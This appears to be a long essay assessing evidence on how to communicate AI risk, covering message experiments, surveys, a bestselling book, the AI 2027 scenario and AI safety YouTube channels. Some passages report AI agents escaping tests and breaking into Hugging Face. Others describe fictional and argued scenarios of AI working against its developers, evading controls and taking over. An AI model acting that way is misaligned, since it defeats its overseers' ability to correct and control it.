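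Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. Its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposes randomly splitting a representative sample into groups, showing each group a different AI harm, and comparing both what people say they would do and what they actually do, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. This design suits the question much better than MaxDiff because participants don't have to guess which message would persuade them.

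The fullest public account of the results comes from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology founder who wants campaigners to lead with present-day harms. The Lab published its findings in March 2026, from a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults whose analysis it had registered in advance. It turned willingness to act into an index:

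| Harm | Index of willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Environmental harm ranked first on the full list and extinction ranked last. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The index only shows how the texts compare with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. If the index is proportional to each text's effect, and reading about environmental harm raised willingness to act by half a point on a ten-point scale, then reading about extinction raised it by 0.07 points. If the environmental text raised it by two points, the extinction text raised it by 0.28. The ratio is the same, but in the first case a campaigner has little reason to prefer any of the texts, because none of them has much effect.

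The petition is the most valuable part of the trial because signing with a real name is an action, though a small one. More than a quarter of all participants signed, but that combined figure does not show whether people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction, or how many would have signed without reading anything. If the trial kept the eight groups in the original plan, each had about 430 people, and a difference of less than about six percentage points between two groups' signing rates could easily be due to chance.

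According to the forum post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The trial assigned texts at random but not anger, so it can't show whether making people angry leads them to act. Existing distrust of technology companies, for example, may make people both angrier after reading and more willing to sign. To test the effect of anger itself, researchers would need two texts with the same facts, only one of them written to provoke anger, and would then compare how many people signed after each.

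Social Change Lab has ties to the climate movement, which matter because its main result was that environmental harm moves people most. Its founder worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and its funders over the year before the proposal included the Climate Emergency Fund. The Lab registered its analysis in advance, which left it much less room to reach the answer climate campaigners would like. But preregistration did not control for how well the Lab wrote each text, and a vivid page about water shortages beside a dull one about superintelligence would produce the same ranking.

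The same research shows that the AI issue people find most threatening is not necessarily the one they are most likely to act on. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports a Social Change Lab finding that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) infers from this result that AI-enabled warfare is the issue most likely to provoke protest. That inference is unsafe, because environmental harm came top when the Lab asked about taking action. People in Britain can be terrified of autonomous weapons and have no idea what to do about them, whereas anyone can attend a planning meeting about a proposed data centre.

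### Why jobs led one study and not the other

Job loss came first in the American test but scored only 58 in the British trial. The main reason may be that Trippenbach and colleagues, who ran the American test, did not include environmental harm, the theme that came first in Britain. The two studies largely agree on the themes that both covered in some form, and job loss did clearly better than extinction in each.

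The rest of the gap probably comes from what the researchers asked people to do. A worker who fears redundancy may find a sentence about jobs compelling and choose it in a MaxDiff survey, but won't necessarily act on it politically. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who responds to a warning only by retraining has taken it seriously but hasn't helped the campaign. People can't protect themselves individually in this way from an environmental threat to their town, so those who worry about it have more reason to organise.

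Country and timing could matter too. The American respondents answered when living costs were a major worry, which Trippenbach and colleagues think raised the score for jobs. The British participants took part around the time of the scandal over Grok, Musk's chatbot, which people had used to make sexualised images of real people. According to the forum post, the Lab saw anger about child safety surge in written answers during the week the scandal peaked. Campaigners therefore shouldn't assume that either ranking holds in other countries or at other times.

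Messages about children are harder to compare. They did very well in the American test, while "harm to relationships" scored 38 in Britain, but the British text was about adults who confide in chatbots rather than a 13-year-old who does. The post's author makes the same point and expects a relationship message about children to do much better.

### Why extinction might leave people cold

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction did poorly. First, people avoid reminders of death, and when they can't, they cling to what they already believe. Second, people underestimate exponential growth. An ability that doubles every three months is 16 times as great after one year and 256 times as great after two, but most people guess far less, so a forecast of rapid takeover sounds absurd to them. Third, people engage more easily with information they can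 connect to their own lives, and they have no experience of an AI takeover.

These explanations are plausible, but the authors acknowledge having no direct evidence that any of them applies to AI. The claim about death rests on terror management theory, which has weaker experimental support than its place in textbooks suggests. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues tried to reproduce one of the theory's classic experiments with 2,220 people at 21 laboratories and failed. The bias about exponential growth is much better established, but it weakens only warnings that depend on speed, not ones such as "We may lose control of machines smarter than we are."

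I think the lack of personal experience is the most useful of the three for campaigners, and the paper's discussion of nuclear weapons helps show why.

 

In 1983 *The Day After*, an American television film about nuclear war, helped to shift opinion even though no viewer had lived through that existential threat. Trippenbach and colleagues respond that viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered cities burning in the Second World War. If they are right, extinction warnings about AI are weak because the threat has no precedent, and a serious enough real incident could make them stronger. Both the American test and the British trial took place before the incidents of summer 2026.

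The paper also uses Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, and the Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher after news reports in August 2025 about the death of a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose at the same time.

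That last coincidence suggests that a single death made people look for a political remedy when hundreds of expert signatures had not. But Google reports searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so "near zero" only means far fewer searches than at the peak. People who fear extinction may search for other phrases, such as "will AI kill us". And a burst of searches after a shocking news story can fade within weeks. The paper presents the data as illustrative and recommends tracking memberships and donations instead, which would be better evidence.

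### What the five-country survey found

Much of the case for leading with present-day harms comes from Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about AI's negative effects than respondents overall.

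Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people see AI as one part of a system that already makes their lives less secure, rather than as a separate problem. This would explain how AI can rank low on a list of issues and still provoke strong feelings when a pollster connects it with work or family.

Seismic also looked for the people campaigners could recruit most easily. It asked respondents to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, combined the answers that tended to go together, and used a statistical model to sort people into 20 groups. Two groups stood out as worried about AI and unusually likely to vote, protest or sign petitions. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, are educated, use AI heavily and fear for their jobs. "World Guardians", about 31 million, are somewhat older and better off, and worry more about society than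 about themselves.

This is useful for deciding where to advertise, but Seismic picked these groups partly because their members already take civic action, which does not show that a message about AI would make them take more. The choice also fits poorly with the theory about insecurity, because the people with the strongest grievances are poorer and trust institutions less, while one of the two recommended groups is affluent.

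One figure attributed to this survey has been repeated more than it should have been. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* states that Seismic found concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while campaigners were talking about it more. If true, this would be strong evidence against extinction messages. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues, writing with Seismic's own staff and citing the same survey, describe that concern as steady at around 60%.

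A single survey from June 2025 cannot by itself measure a change over two years. The 67% must come from an earlier poll, and different wording could easily produce a gap of 30 points. The two descriptions cannot both be right about the same question, and the one from Seismic's own researchers deserves more weight. The post also misreports the paper elsewhere. It credits Trippenbach and colleagues with arguing that extinction stories lack a victim to rescue, but their third barrier is the lack of personal reference points. The supposed halving therefore gives campaigners no reliable evidence in either direction.

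### Texts that change what people believe

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that people can worry about only so many things, so a public that fears superintelligence will pay less attention to biased software or lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

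Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than existential ones throughout. The sample is large, so this is good evidence that the two worries do not compete among readers. But a legislative committee with time for only one AI bill has to choose, and no experiment on newspaper readers can show whether talk of extinction affects its choice.

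Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI as if it were human changes what people think of it. Critics often complain that writers describe AI this way and that doing so inflates both hopes and fears. Between January and May 2026 the researchers recruited Americans online and asked for their views on AI before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. Some participants read that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read the same passage with "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Half of these participants read about language models and half about the recommendation systems that suggest films or products. The researchers kept only the 815 people who passed a reading test.

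The human-like wording made little or no difference to people's views on who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control, whether AI will replace workers, or whether safety testing works. Hou and colleagues tested this with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit "some effect". An ordinary test may find no effect only because the study was too small to detect one, but here the data favoured no effect or a small one.

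A separate group of 97 people read excerpts from articles about severe dangers from AI, including one that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views shifted substantially, and they began to describe AI in more human terms. The claims a text makes about the danger matter much more than whether it says a model "wants" something, so campaigners probably gain little by adding such wording, and editors probably do little to calm readers by removing it.

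The researchers included the 97 mainly to check that their method could detect a change. They did not vary which danger people read about, so the result doesn't show whether extinction or some other harm caused the change. The conditions also favoured finding an effect. Participants were paid $16.50 each to read carefully, which few people do with a leaflet, and they answered questions immediately afterwards, when it was fairly obvious what the articles were meant to convey.

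*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable person raised it significantly more than stories about numbers of victims. Participants rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained the difference. That explanation is less certain than the main result, because the researchers assigned the stories at random but could only ask people how vivid they found them.

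This seems to conflict with the American message test, in which Trippenbach and colleagues found that plain statements of risk worked better than emotional storytelling. The difference is probably due to length, since a full story has room to make a reader care about a person and a one-line message, such as the one about the AI therapist, does not. A campaigner with two minutes of video can probably use a victim's story, while one writing a petition headline should probably just state the danger.

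None of these experiments shows that the change lasts, and evidence from election campaigns gives reason to doubt that it does. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) randomised when and where a candidate for governor of Texas advertised, and found strong effects that mostly disappeared within about a week. Worry about AI may fade more slowly than a preference for a candidate, because news coverage can renew it, but researchers would have to contact participants again after a month or two to find out.

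### A real incident as the message

In summer 2026 the research firm Engagious tested whether a warning could persuade people who had resisted expert opinion. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences persuade them and which put them off.

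The July script warned of catastrophic risks and quoted Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the quotes with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect", and that participants who had dismissed future dangers as fearmongering now took them seriously.

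The result fits the explanation that extinction warnings had lacked a precedent. It may also reflect who was speaking. A conservative who thinks AI executives are promoting their products has reason to discount their predictions, but less reason to doubt something that has already happened, especially when the company admitted it. In Seismic's survey, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

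Still, this was a comparison between two sets of conversations, and Engagious changed other things in the script as well. It dropped the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which AI users had disliked, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. It also began to acknowledge that the dangers sounded like science fiction, after which participants started mentioning *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious gave no participant numbers in its summary and did not name its client, though the test was clearly meant to find a winning case for regulation. A proper experiment would give half of a large sample the executives' warnings and the other half the incident, with everything else identical.

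Perhaps more importantly, participants in the July groups supported all six policies Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The six were government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting, an emergency "kill switch", tighter controls on chip exports, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does not, and more local control over data centres. Conservatives were reluctant to embrace "more regulation" in general but accepted specific measures. Some conservative men objected that American rules would not bind China, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement.

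If that holds more widely, campaigners can win public approval for safety laws without convincing people of the extinction risk, though that belief may be needed to make the laws seem urgent enough to affect a vote. Engagious measured reactions in a room and did not test whether the belief affects votes.

### What people do outside a survey

Campaigners cite petitions and protests, which show what people do when no researcher is watching. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares one of each. In February 2026, about 300 people joined a London protest that PauseAI helped to organise. A petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project. The post presents this contrast as the British trial's result "written in behaviour".

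The comparison is poor because marching through London takes a day and signing a petition takes a minute. Comparing petitions with each other gives a different impression. *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a Care2 petition to Congress for binding safety laws, had 29,455 signatures by late October 2026, so people will evidently sign a petition about extinction. But Care2 is a large petition site that promoted the petition after a month of alarming news, and there is no matching petition about jobs or children to show whether another headline would have done better.

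The numbers for data centres are larger still. According to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), residents sent more than 96,000 emails to Seattle's city council before it adopted a moratorium. Part of the difference must be that the council had the power to give residents what they wanted. Someone who fears extinction has no similar body to write to, and the remedy they want may require an agreement with China. Warnings about extinction may therefore have a weak record partly because they lack an obvious and achievable demand, which campaigners can fix more easily than they can change how people think about death.

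### Whether to lead with near-term harms

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners start with harms people already recognise, then use the resulting pressure to win laws that also guard against catastrophe. For example, public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which could also help with the most dangerous models.

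Environmental politics offers a precedent for uniting campaigners with different concerns, as people who cared about clean air, wildlife or energy supplies gradually came to support a common programme. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the climate movement with making a global problem tangible by tying it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion who helped set up the British campaign Pull the Plug, told Transformer that campaigners need not choose between present harms and "less likely but very serious scenarios", and that the two camps had to come together to have an effect.

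A parent who signs a petition about chatbots and children may feel used on later learning that the organiser mainly fears human extinction. Whether the organiser misled them depends largely on what the petition asked for. Coalition members often have different motives, and a church doesn't deceive a trade union by supporting a higher minimum wage for religious reasons. The parent has got what they signed for if the organiser would want the children's law even if there were no risk of extinction.

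The strategy becomes deceptive when an organiser chooses a measure for its effect on frontier developers but presents it as child protection, or tells residents that a data centre threatens their water without caring whether it does. It is also deceptive to collect signatures about children and then tell a senator that the signers are afraid of superintelligence. Campaigners who do these things risk other people's reputations as well as their own. Trippenbach and colleagues have published the strategy, and an industry lobbyist could quote it to suggest that every parent at a hearing is a front for someone else's cause.

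Being open about the aim of preventing extinction can put off some supporters. One reader who commented on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thinks the risk is greatly exaggerated and would not join a movement devoted to it, partly because such a movement would help AI companies' marketing. The same reader would join a movement that dealt with harms already visible. People like this might leave a coalition that talked about both. But concealing that aim only postpones the problem, because the campaign will eventually have to say what it wants from frontier developers, and by then those members will have a better reason to leave.

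Mentioning catastrophe may also do campaigners little harm. Engagious began with jobs, children and data centres, moved on to the Hugging Face incident, and only then described the possibility that AI by itself could threaten humanity. This order hid nothing, and Engagious reports that it worked with men and women of both political leanings. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning catastrophe does not make people care less about the harms that already concern them.

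Nobody has tested whether adding extinction to a near-term message puts people off acting. The American test and the British trial compared extinction with other subjects, but a campaigner can mention both. The experiment would be cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a text about harm to children, the same text followed by a paragraph on extinction, or a text on extinction alone. They could then offer everyone the same petition and contact them again a month later. If the combined text did about as well as the one on children, campaigners would have no practical reason to keep quiet about their larger aim of preventing extinction.

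An honest coalition can still win the wrong law. Leicht points out in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that most public support for regulating AI does not come from the arguments that motivate safety researchers. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign on present harms could stall at shallow measures that satisfy the public, such as chatbot age limits, parental controls and content warnings.

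The comparison with climate change is weaker here than it looks, because many harms from AI don't share a cause. Car exhaust pollutes the air and warms the planet, so a city that cuts traffic to help children breathe also cuts carbon emissions. But an age check on a companion chatbot does nothing about a model that can break into computer networks, and a test for whether a chatbot encourages self-harm won't show whether the same model can evade its developer's controls. A law aimed at one AI harm can still help with others through the institutions it creates, which include inspectors with access to models, a duty to report incidents, and a regulator that can demand new tests.

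Britain's Online Safety Act offers some encouragement. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a campaign that followed a teenager's death helped to produce the law, under which ministers can add offences and the regulator, Ofcom, can extend its codes without new legislation. The government later extended the law to AI chatbots. But the law has expanded mostly to cover other online harms and has not become a system for testing frontier models before release. The post concedes that the step from visible harms to rules for frontier models is unproven.

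Campaigners can improve their chances by deciding exactly what to demand before they recruit supporters. A legislature can satisfy a petition for "action to protect children from AI" by requiring an age check. It would be much harder to present an age check as an answer to a petition for independent testing before release, with authority to add tests for other dangers. Parents who signed that petition would also know from the start that the law was meant to do more than protect their own children.

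## A book, a scenario and online video: reaching a mass audience

People in the message experiments read the warnings because researchers asked them to, and sometimes paid them. Books and videos reach only people who choose them over other ways to spend their time. In 2025 a bestselling book, an imagined timeline called *AI 2027* and a handful of YouTube channels all attracted large audiences.

It is harder to say what they achieved. As in the experiments, changing what people believe is different from getting them to act. Mass media can also be measured by reach, meaning how many people saw the warning and for how long. Most of the published figures measure reach because websites and bookshops record it automatically.

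### The book and its launch

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. Soares's *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025) describes it as concise, at about 60,000 words, and meant for a broad audience.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how companies make modern AI. Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, and a model can score well while having goals nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine much smarter than people would pursue whatever goals it had, and that keeping humans alive would almost never be the most efficient way to achieve them. They argue that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, because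 a machine able to defeat humanity would not allow a second attempt. They therefore call for companies to stop developing superintelligence immediately.

MIRI treated the launch as a campaign. MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a newsletter item from July, calls the book its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public". MIRI offered two online events to people who preordered, including a conversation between Soares and the blogger Tim Urban, and invited supporters to compete to design the advertisements. A MIRI employee also encouraged effective altruists to preorder in *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Preorders count towards a book's first week of sales, which improves its chance of reaching a bestseller list and being noticed by strangers.

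The book became a New York Times bestseller, and according to the publisher's description on Apple Books, the New Yorker and the Guardian put it among their best books of 2025. But a place on the bestseller list shows only that a book outsold most others in a given week. Preorders reportedly stood at about 5,000 at one point in the summer, and many of those buyers must have already agreed with its argument. The first week's sales therefore partly reflected how well MIRI could mobilise its own supporters.

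The endorsements worked partly like a signed letter, by showing that people would publicly treat the extinction threat as credible. *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says its writer had expected few of those who found the threat credible to say so in public, especially under such a blunt title, but concluded that there were more than expected. Some endorsers came from outside the usual circle, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, who called the book "sober but highly readable", and Emma Sky, a foreign policy specialist at Yale, who is quoted in MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025). Endorsements are a poor guide to a book's reception, though, because publishers print only the good ones.

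Reviewers who already knew the subject disagreed about whether the book's certainty was a strength. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander writes that when he was considering MIRI for a grant, he asked what it had that better-connected groups lacked, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander counts himself among the many people in AI safety who are uncertain and confused, which makes it hard for them to rally the public.

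Clara Collier was much less impressed. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, she points out that roughly the first two thirds of the book retell a story its authors and their circle had worked out online by about 2008. A field of AI safety research has developed since then, and many of its members do not share MIRI's view.

Much of this dispute is about whether developers can learn from weaker models. If they can find and fix bad goals in systems that are too weak to take over, and the fixes still work in stronger ones, then the claim weakens from "everyone dies" to "there is a serious risk that everyone dies". Yudkowsky and Soares think the fixes will fail when they matter, because a model that could take over is in a different situation from every model its developers tested. Neither side can prove its case in advance. A reader who accepts only the weaker claim can still support a halt, though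 the book's title states the stronger one.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

Sales and reviews do not show whether the book persuades anyone. The best available evidence comes from a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares attendees' views when they arrived with their views when they left.

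About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 who completed both surveys. Only four of them were undergraduates, half worked outside academia and another 15% were retired. They were unusually well informed, since 47% said they had already heard "a great deal" about the subject or were experts.

The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies proceed "largely unimpeded". The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. That overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one to the middle of the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and stayed the same for 54.

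| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew least shifted their views the most, as a campaigner would hope. The experts shifted slightly in the other direction, but that change came from two people and could easily be chance. Agreement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96% and could hardly have risen further.

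Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who choose to spend an evening on a book with this title are not typical. Before Soares spoke, the median attendee put the risk at 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, which lacked the clause about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5%. The newcomers in this audience were curious enough to come, and newcomers who would never attend might react quite differently.

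There was also no control group. Some people would probably change their answer simply because they had spent an hour thinking about the question, or because they could tell what the speaker hoped to hear. To separate these effects from the argument, Kestin and Soares could have randomly sent half the audience to an equally good talk on why the risk is overstated. If that half had moved down by 6 points, the result would mainly show that people move towards the view of whoever has just spoken. The small p-values make it unlikely that the rise was random noise, but they don't show what caused it.

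Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would fall to about 4 points. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, though the survey was anonymous and the paper reports the experts' result, which is unfavourable to him. The study measured belief within minutes of the talk. Nobody asked the audience to do anything, or checked a month later whether the change had lasted.

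### Why *AI 2027* had a date

The book leaves open when superintelligence will arrive. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, instead sets out a timeline in a month-by-month story. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Alexander, who reviewed MIRI's book, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027, and China steals its model. AI systems then improve themselves until, by the end of the year, they far surpass people at everything. OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is working against it, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few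 months and narrowly keep control.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains the format in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Many people had warned of an AI takeover in general terms, but hardly anyone had worked through the sequence of events. A specific story gives critics something definite to dispute and feels more real to ordinary readers than an abstract argument. Lifland and his co-authors added the hopeful ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They tried to write an ending in which humanity had a comfortable margin for error, but could not make the politics believable.

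The story reached far more people than its writers expected. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025) reports almost a million visitors to the website within a few weeks and 166,000 views of one long interview. Vice President JD Vance is quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a hostile critique, as saying he had read the scenario. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. By then AI agents had broken out of tests and company heads were calling for a slowdown, so the scenario only partly explains the invitation.

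Having a vice president as a reader is valuable, but it doesn't show what he took from the scenario. Gyges argues that only someone already committed to AI safety would think safety was the main point, because the thriller about an arms race with China overshadows it. This is a fair worry. The stolen model and America's shrinking lead over China supply most of the plot's tension, and an official who remembers those could reasonably conclude that America should go faster. The authors wrote that they were aiming for predictive accuracy and that the scenario was not a recommendation, and they left readers to draw their own conclusions.

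### How the dates moved

A precise date is easy to remember, but people can also hold it against its authors. Lifland thinks the title made many readers focus on 2027 itself more than the team had expected. Max Harms of MIRI predicted early on, in the institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, that people would look back on the scenario and call it too fast, because real life contains wars, tariffs and scandals that a smooth story leaves out.

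The authors picked 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year, but the most likely year can still be improbable. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that AI surpasses people before 2027, then 20% for 2027, 15% for 2028, 12% for 2029 and smaller amounts for each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AI surpasses people by the end of that year is only 25%. The total passes 50% in 2029, which makes 2029 the median. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028. Alexander admits in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the earlier year partly because "it would be annoying to change".

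AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the two lead forecasters' medians for artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI better than top human experts at virtually everything:

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
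| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers reported the later forecast. A typical headline was the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (2026). The AI Futures Project complained that several outlets had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which makes Kokotajlo's delay look like about three and a half years instead of about two and a half. The complaint is correct, but the project had put the most likely year in the scenario's title, and it added a note to the website explaining how that year differs from the median only in November 2025.

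Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and later data raised that to about 75%. By then their timelines had begun to shorten again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly more in August.

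The largest revision came on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. By their calculation, that puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the story. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. However, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and a figure near the bottom of that range would leave much of the revision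 unsupported.

Anyone who dropped the scenario in January because its author had "delayed" the date therefore did so at a bad time. But the dated title is still a poor way to communicate. A casual reader has now heard 2027, then 2030, then 2027 again, and may conclude that the forecasters are guessing. If 2027 passes quietly, opponents will quote the title for years. The authors have also become advocates. The November update calls for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowing of development, which gives sceptics a reason to suspect that the forecast was shaped to support that demand.

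Still, without dates nobody could have graded the story at 65% or found the mistakes in its model. Lifland credits outside critics with finding several of those mistakes. He is more disappointed that so few people wrote good rival scenarios, because prompting them had been one of the main hopes for the project.

### What a minute of video is worth

Many people met *AI 2027* as a film. The careers charity 80,000 Hours spent about $126,000 on a video version for its YouTube channel, AI in Context. Donors who pay for such videos want to know which ones are worth the money, and in September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to tell them. They modelled the project on GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute (QAVM):

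$$\text{QAVM} = \text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{share watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

*Qa*, the quality of the audience, is 1 for a random person and higher for someone with more influence over the future. *Qf* is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber. *Qm* runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear. Dividing the total by the cost gives a score for each channel.

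For Miles's own channel, Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer minutes over ten years at a cost of $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. He gave the audience a weight of 12. Miles's *Qf* is 1 by definition and *Qm* is also 1, so the score is about 379.

Miles then replied in the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), the same study posted on another site. He said his channel's watch time was actually 46.4 million minutes, and that videos he had presented for a larger channel, Computerphile, added roughly 97 million. He put his grants at about $300,000, though Chen explained that the $1 million figure was meant to include the value of unpaid work.

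| Assumptions for Miles | Minutes (millions) | Cost | Audience weight | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 31.6 | $1 million | 12 | 379 |
| Actual watch time on his channel | 46.4 | $1 million | 12 | 557 |
| Computerphile videos included | 143.7 | $1 million | 12 | 1,724 |
| Computerphile included, grants only | 143.7 | $300,000 | 12 | 5,747 |
| Original estimate, lower audience weight | 31.6 | $1 million | 4 | 126 |

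The last row uses the audience weight that Abramovitch gave Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers. Every row describes the same man's videos, but the highest score is 45 times the lowest.

Better records can fix the minutes and the costs, but the weights are harder to fix. Abramovitch settled on a weight of 12 after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first. Abramovitch met nearly all of them at Mox, a San Francisco workspace, or at a regular social evening. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, objected that Miles was just the earliest and had for years been almost the only one. Miles's fame among people who already care about AI safety is decent evidence that he recruited some of them, and three people told Abramovitch that they work in the field because of Miles's videos. But it is much weaker evidence about the average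 viewer, to whom the weight applies.

Trazzi disputed his own score too. He said Abramovitch had undercounted the minutes people spent on his TikTok clips by a factor of ten, and he rated their quality at 1.0 rather than Abramovitch's 0.1. Together, these differences could change the result a hundredfold.

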